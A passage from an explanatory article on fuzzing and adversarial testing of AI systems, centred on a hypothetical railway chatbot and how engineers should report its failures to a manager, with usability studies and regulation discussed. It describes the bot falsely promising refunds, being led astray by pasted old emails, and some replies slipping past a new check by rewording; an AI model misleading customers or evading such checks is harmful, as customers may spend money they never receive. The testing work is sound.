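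The railway company could draw a very small map of its own. Suppose the fuzzer had run 10,000 conversations of each of four kinds. The 240 confirmed failures might look like this:

| | Short conversation | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Customer mentions money problems | 45 | 160 |
| Customer doesn't mention them | 5 | 30 |

The bot broke the rule about six times as often when the customer mentioned money problems, and more often in long conversations than in short ones. The fuzzer generated these conversations, so the table shows who is most at risk but not how often real customers are affected.

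It also helps the engineers group the failures by cause. When they read the 35 failures in the bottom row, they notice that in each one the customer had pasted in an old email approving a refund for a different journey. So the 46 "distinct failures" in the original report have only two causes. The engineers can test a grouping by checking whether one change stops all the failures in a group. This test is less clear-cut for a trained model than for ordinary code, because retraining can affect many kinds of reply at once.

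### Even programmers struggle with fuzzers

The people who run fuzzers also find them difficult. Plöger, Meier and Smith (2021), in *A Qualitative Usability Evaluation of the Clang Static Analyzer and libFuzzer*, tested both tools with 32 computer science master's students and six people who compete in hacking contests. Most had little trouble using the Clang Static Analyzer, which checks code without running it, but they had severe problems getting the fuzzer, libFuzzer, to run at all.

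The same researchers then compared LibFuzzer with AFL in *A Usability Evaluation of AFL and libFuzzer with CS Students* (Plöger, Meier and Smith, 2023), and AFL did better overall. In the experiment, 47 students worked for up to 20 hours each, but only 17 finished all the tasks, and even they found some steps complex and confusing. The paper calls fuzzing "a tool created by experts for experts".

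Students may not be typical, so Plöger repeated the comparison with freelance developers, and the results supported the earlier ones. In *On the Usability of Coverage-Based Fuzzing of C/C++ Programs* (Plöger, 2024), he also found no practical difference between people who fuzzed their own code and people who fuzzed someone else's, which suggests that unfamiliar code was not the main difficulty. Usability is also a problem in working projects. *The Human Side of Fuzzing* sorted 829 fuzzing-related reports from the code-sharing site GitHub into 39 types of problem, and fuzzer usability was the most common.

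These studies all concern people who set up and run fuzzers. None asked a manager or a member of the public to read a fuzzing report and explain what it meant, so we can mostly only guess how badly such readers misunderstand the numbers. They seem unlikely to do better than computer science students.

In a large organisation, the person who has to explain a failure may not have run the test. The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing in the Large* describes the usual arrangement, in which many fuzzers send crashes to a central store and several people deal with them. Anything the tester knew but didn't record, such as why a seed was included, is easily lost.

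### What rules and company reports ask for

The EU's AI Act and official US guidance on secure software cover what to test and record, but not how to explain a failure count to someone outside the field. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't mention fuzzing. The voluntary US Secure Software Development Framework lists fuzzing as one way to find mistakes in how software handles input, and its 2024 supplement on generative AI, SP 800-218A, recommends red teaming and adversarial testing for models.

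AI companies write their system cards partly for outsiders, but outsiders often can't check them. In the two cards that Moshood and colleagues examined, only about half of the safety claims were testable with prompts. To check a claim based on automated testing, a reader would need to know at least the number of tests, where the inputs came from, who or what decided that a reply was a failure, and how many failures people confirmed. The railway report gives only the number of tests in full.

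### The railway report, rewritten

Before rewriting their report, the engineers need to know how often the bot makes false promises in real conversations, which the fuzzer couldn't tell them. Staff have read 3,000 real conversations from before the fix and found six false promises. At about 2,000 conversations a day, that is about four false promises a day, with a 95% interval of roughly one to nine. Staff have also read 3,000 conversations from after the fix and found none, so by the rule of three, the rate is now probably below 1 in 1,000, or two a day.

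The engineers keep the original table for anyone who wants to repeat the campaign. The manager gets this:

> Until 3 June, our chatbot sometimes told customers that they would get a refund, although only staff can approve one. This probably happened about four times a day, or in 1 of every 500 conversations, but the true number could be anywhere from one to nine a day. Customers who mentioned money problems were most at risk. In one test, we told the bot that our rent was due on Friday, then asked whether we would get back £32 for a late train. It replied that the money was on its way. We sent the same two messages ten times, and it made the promise seven times. It also made false promises to customers who pasted in an old email about a different refund. The bot can't pay anyone, so no money went out by mistake, but some customers may have spent money that they thought was coming. We are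 contacting the six we know about. On 3 June we added a check that blocks any reply promising a refund and explains how to apply instead. We have since read 3,000 real conversations and found no false promises, though there could still be up to about two a day that we missed. When we repeated our automated tests with new questions, three replies got past the check by calling the refund "as good as done", and we are working on that now. We have tested the bot only in English and Spanish, so we don't know how it behaves in other languages.
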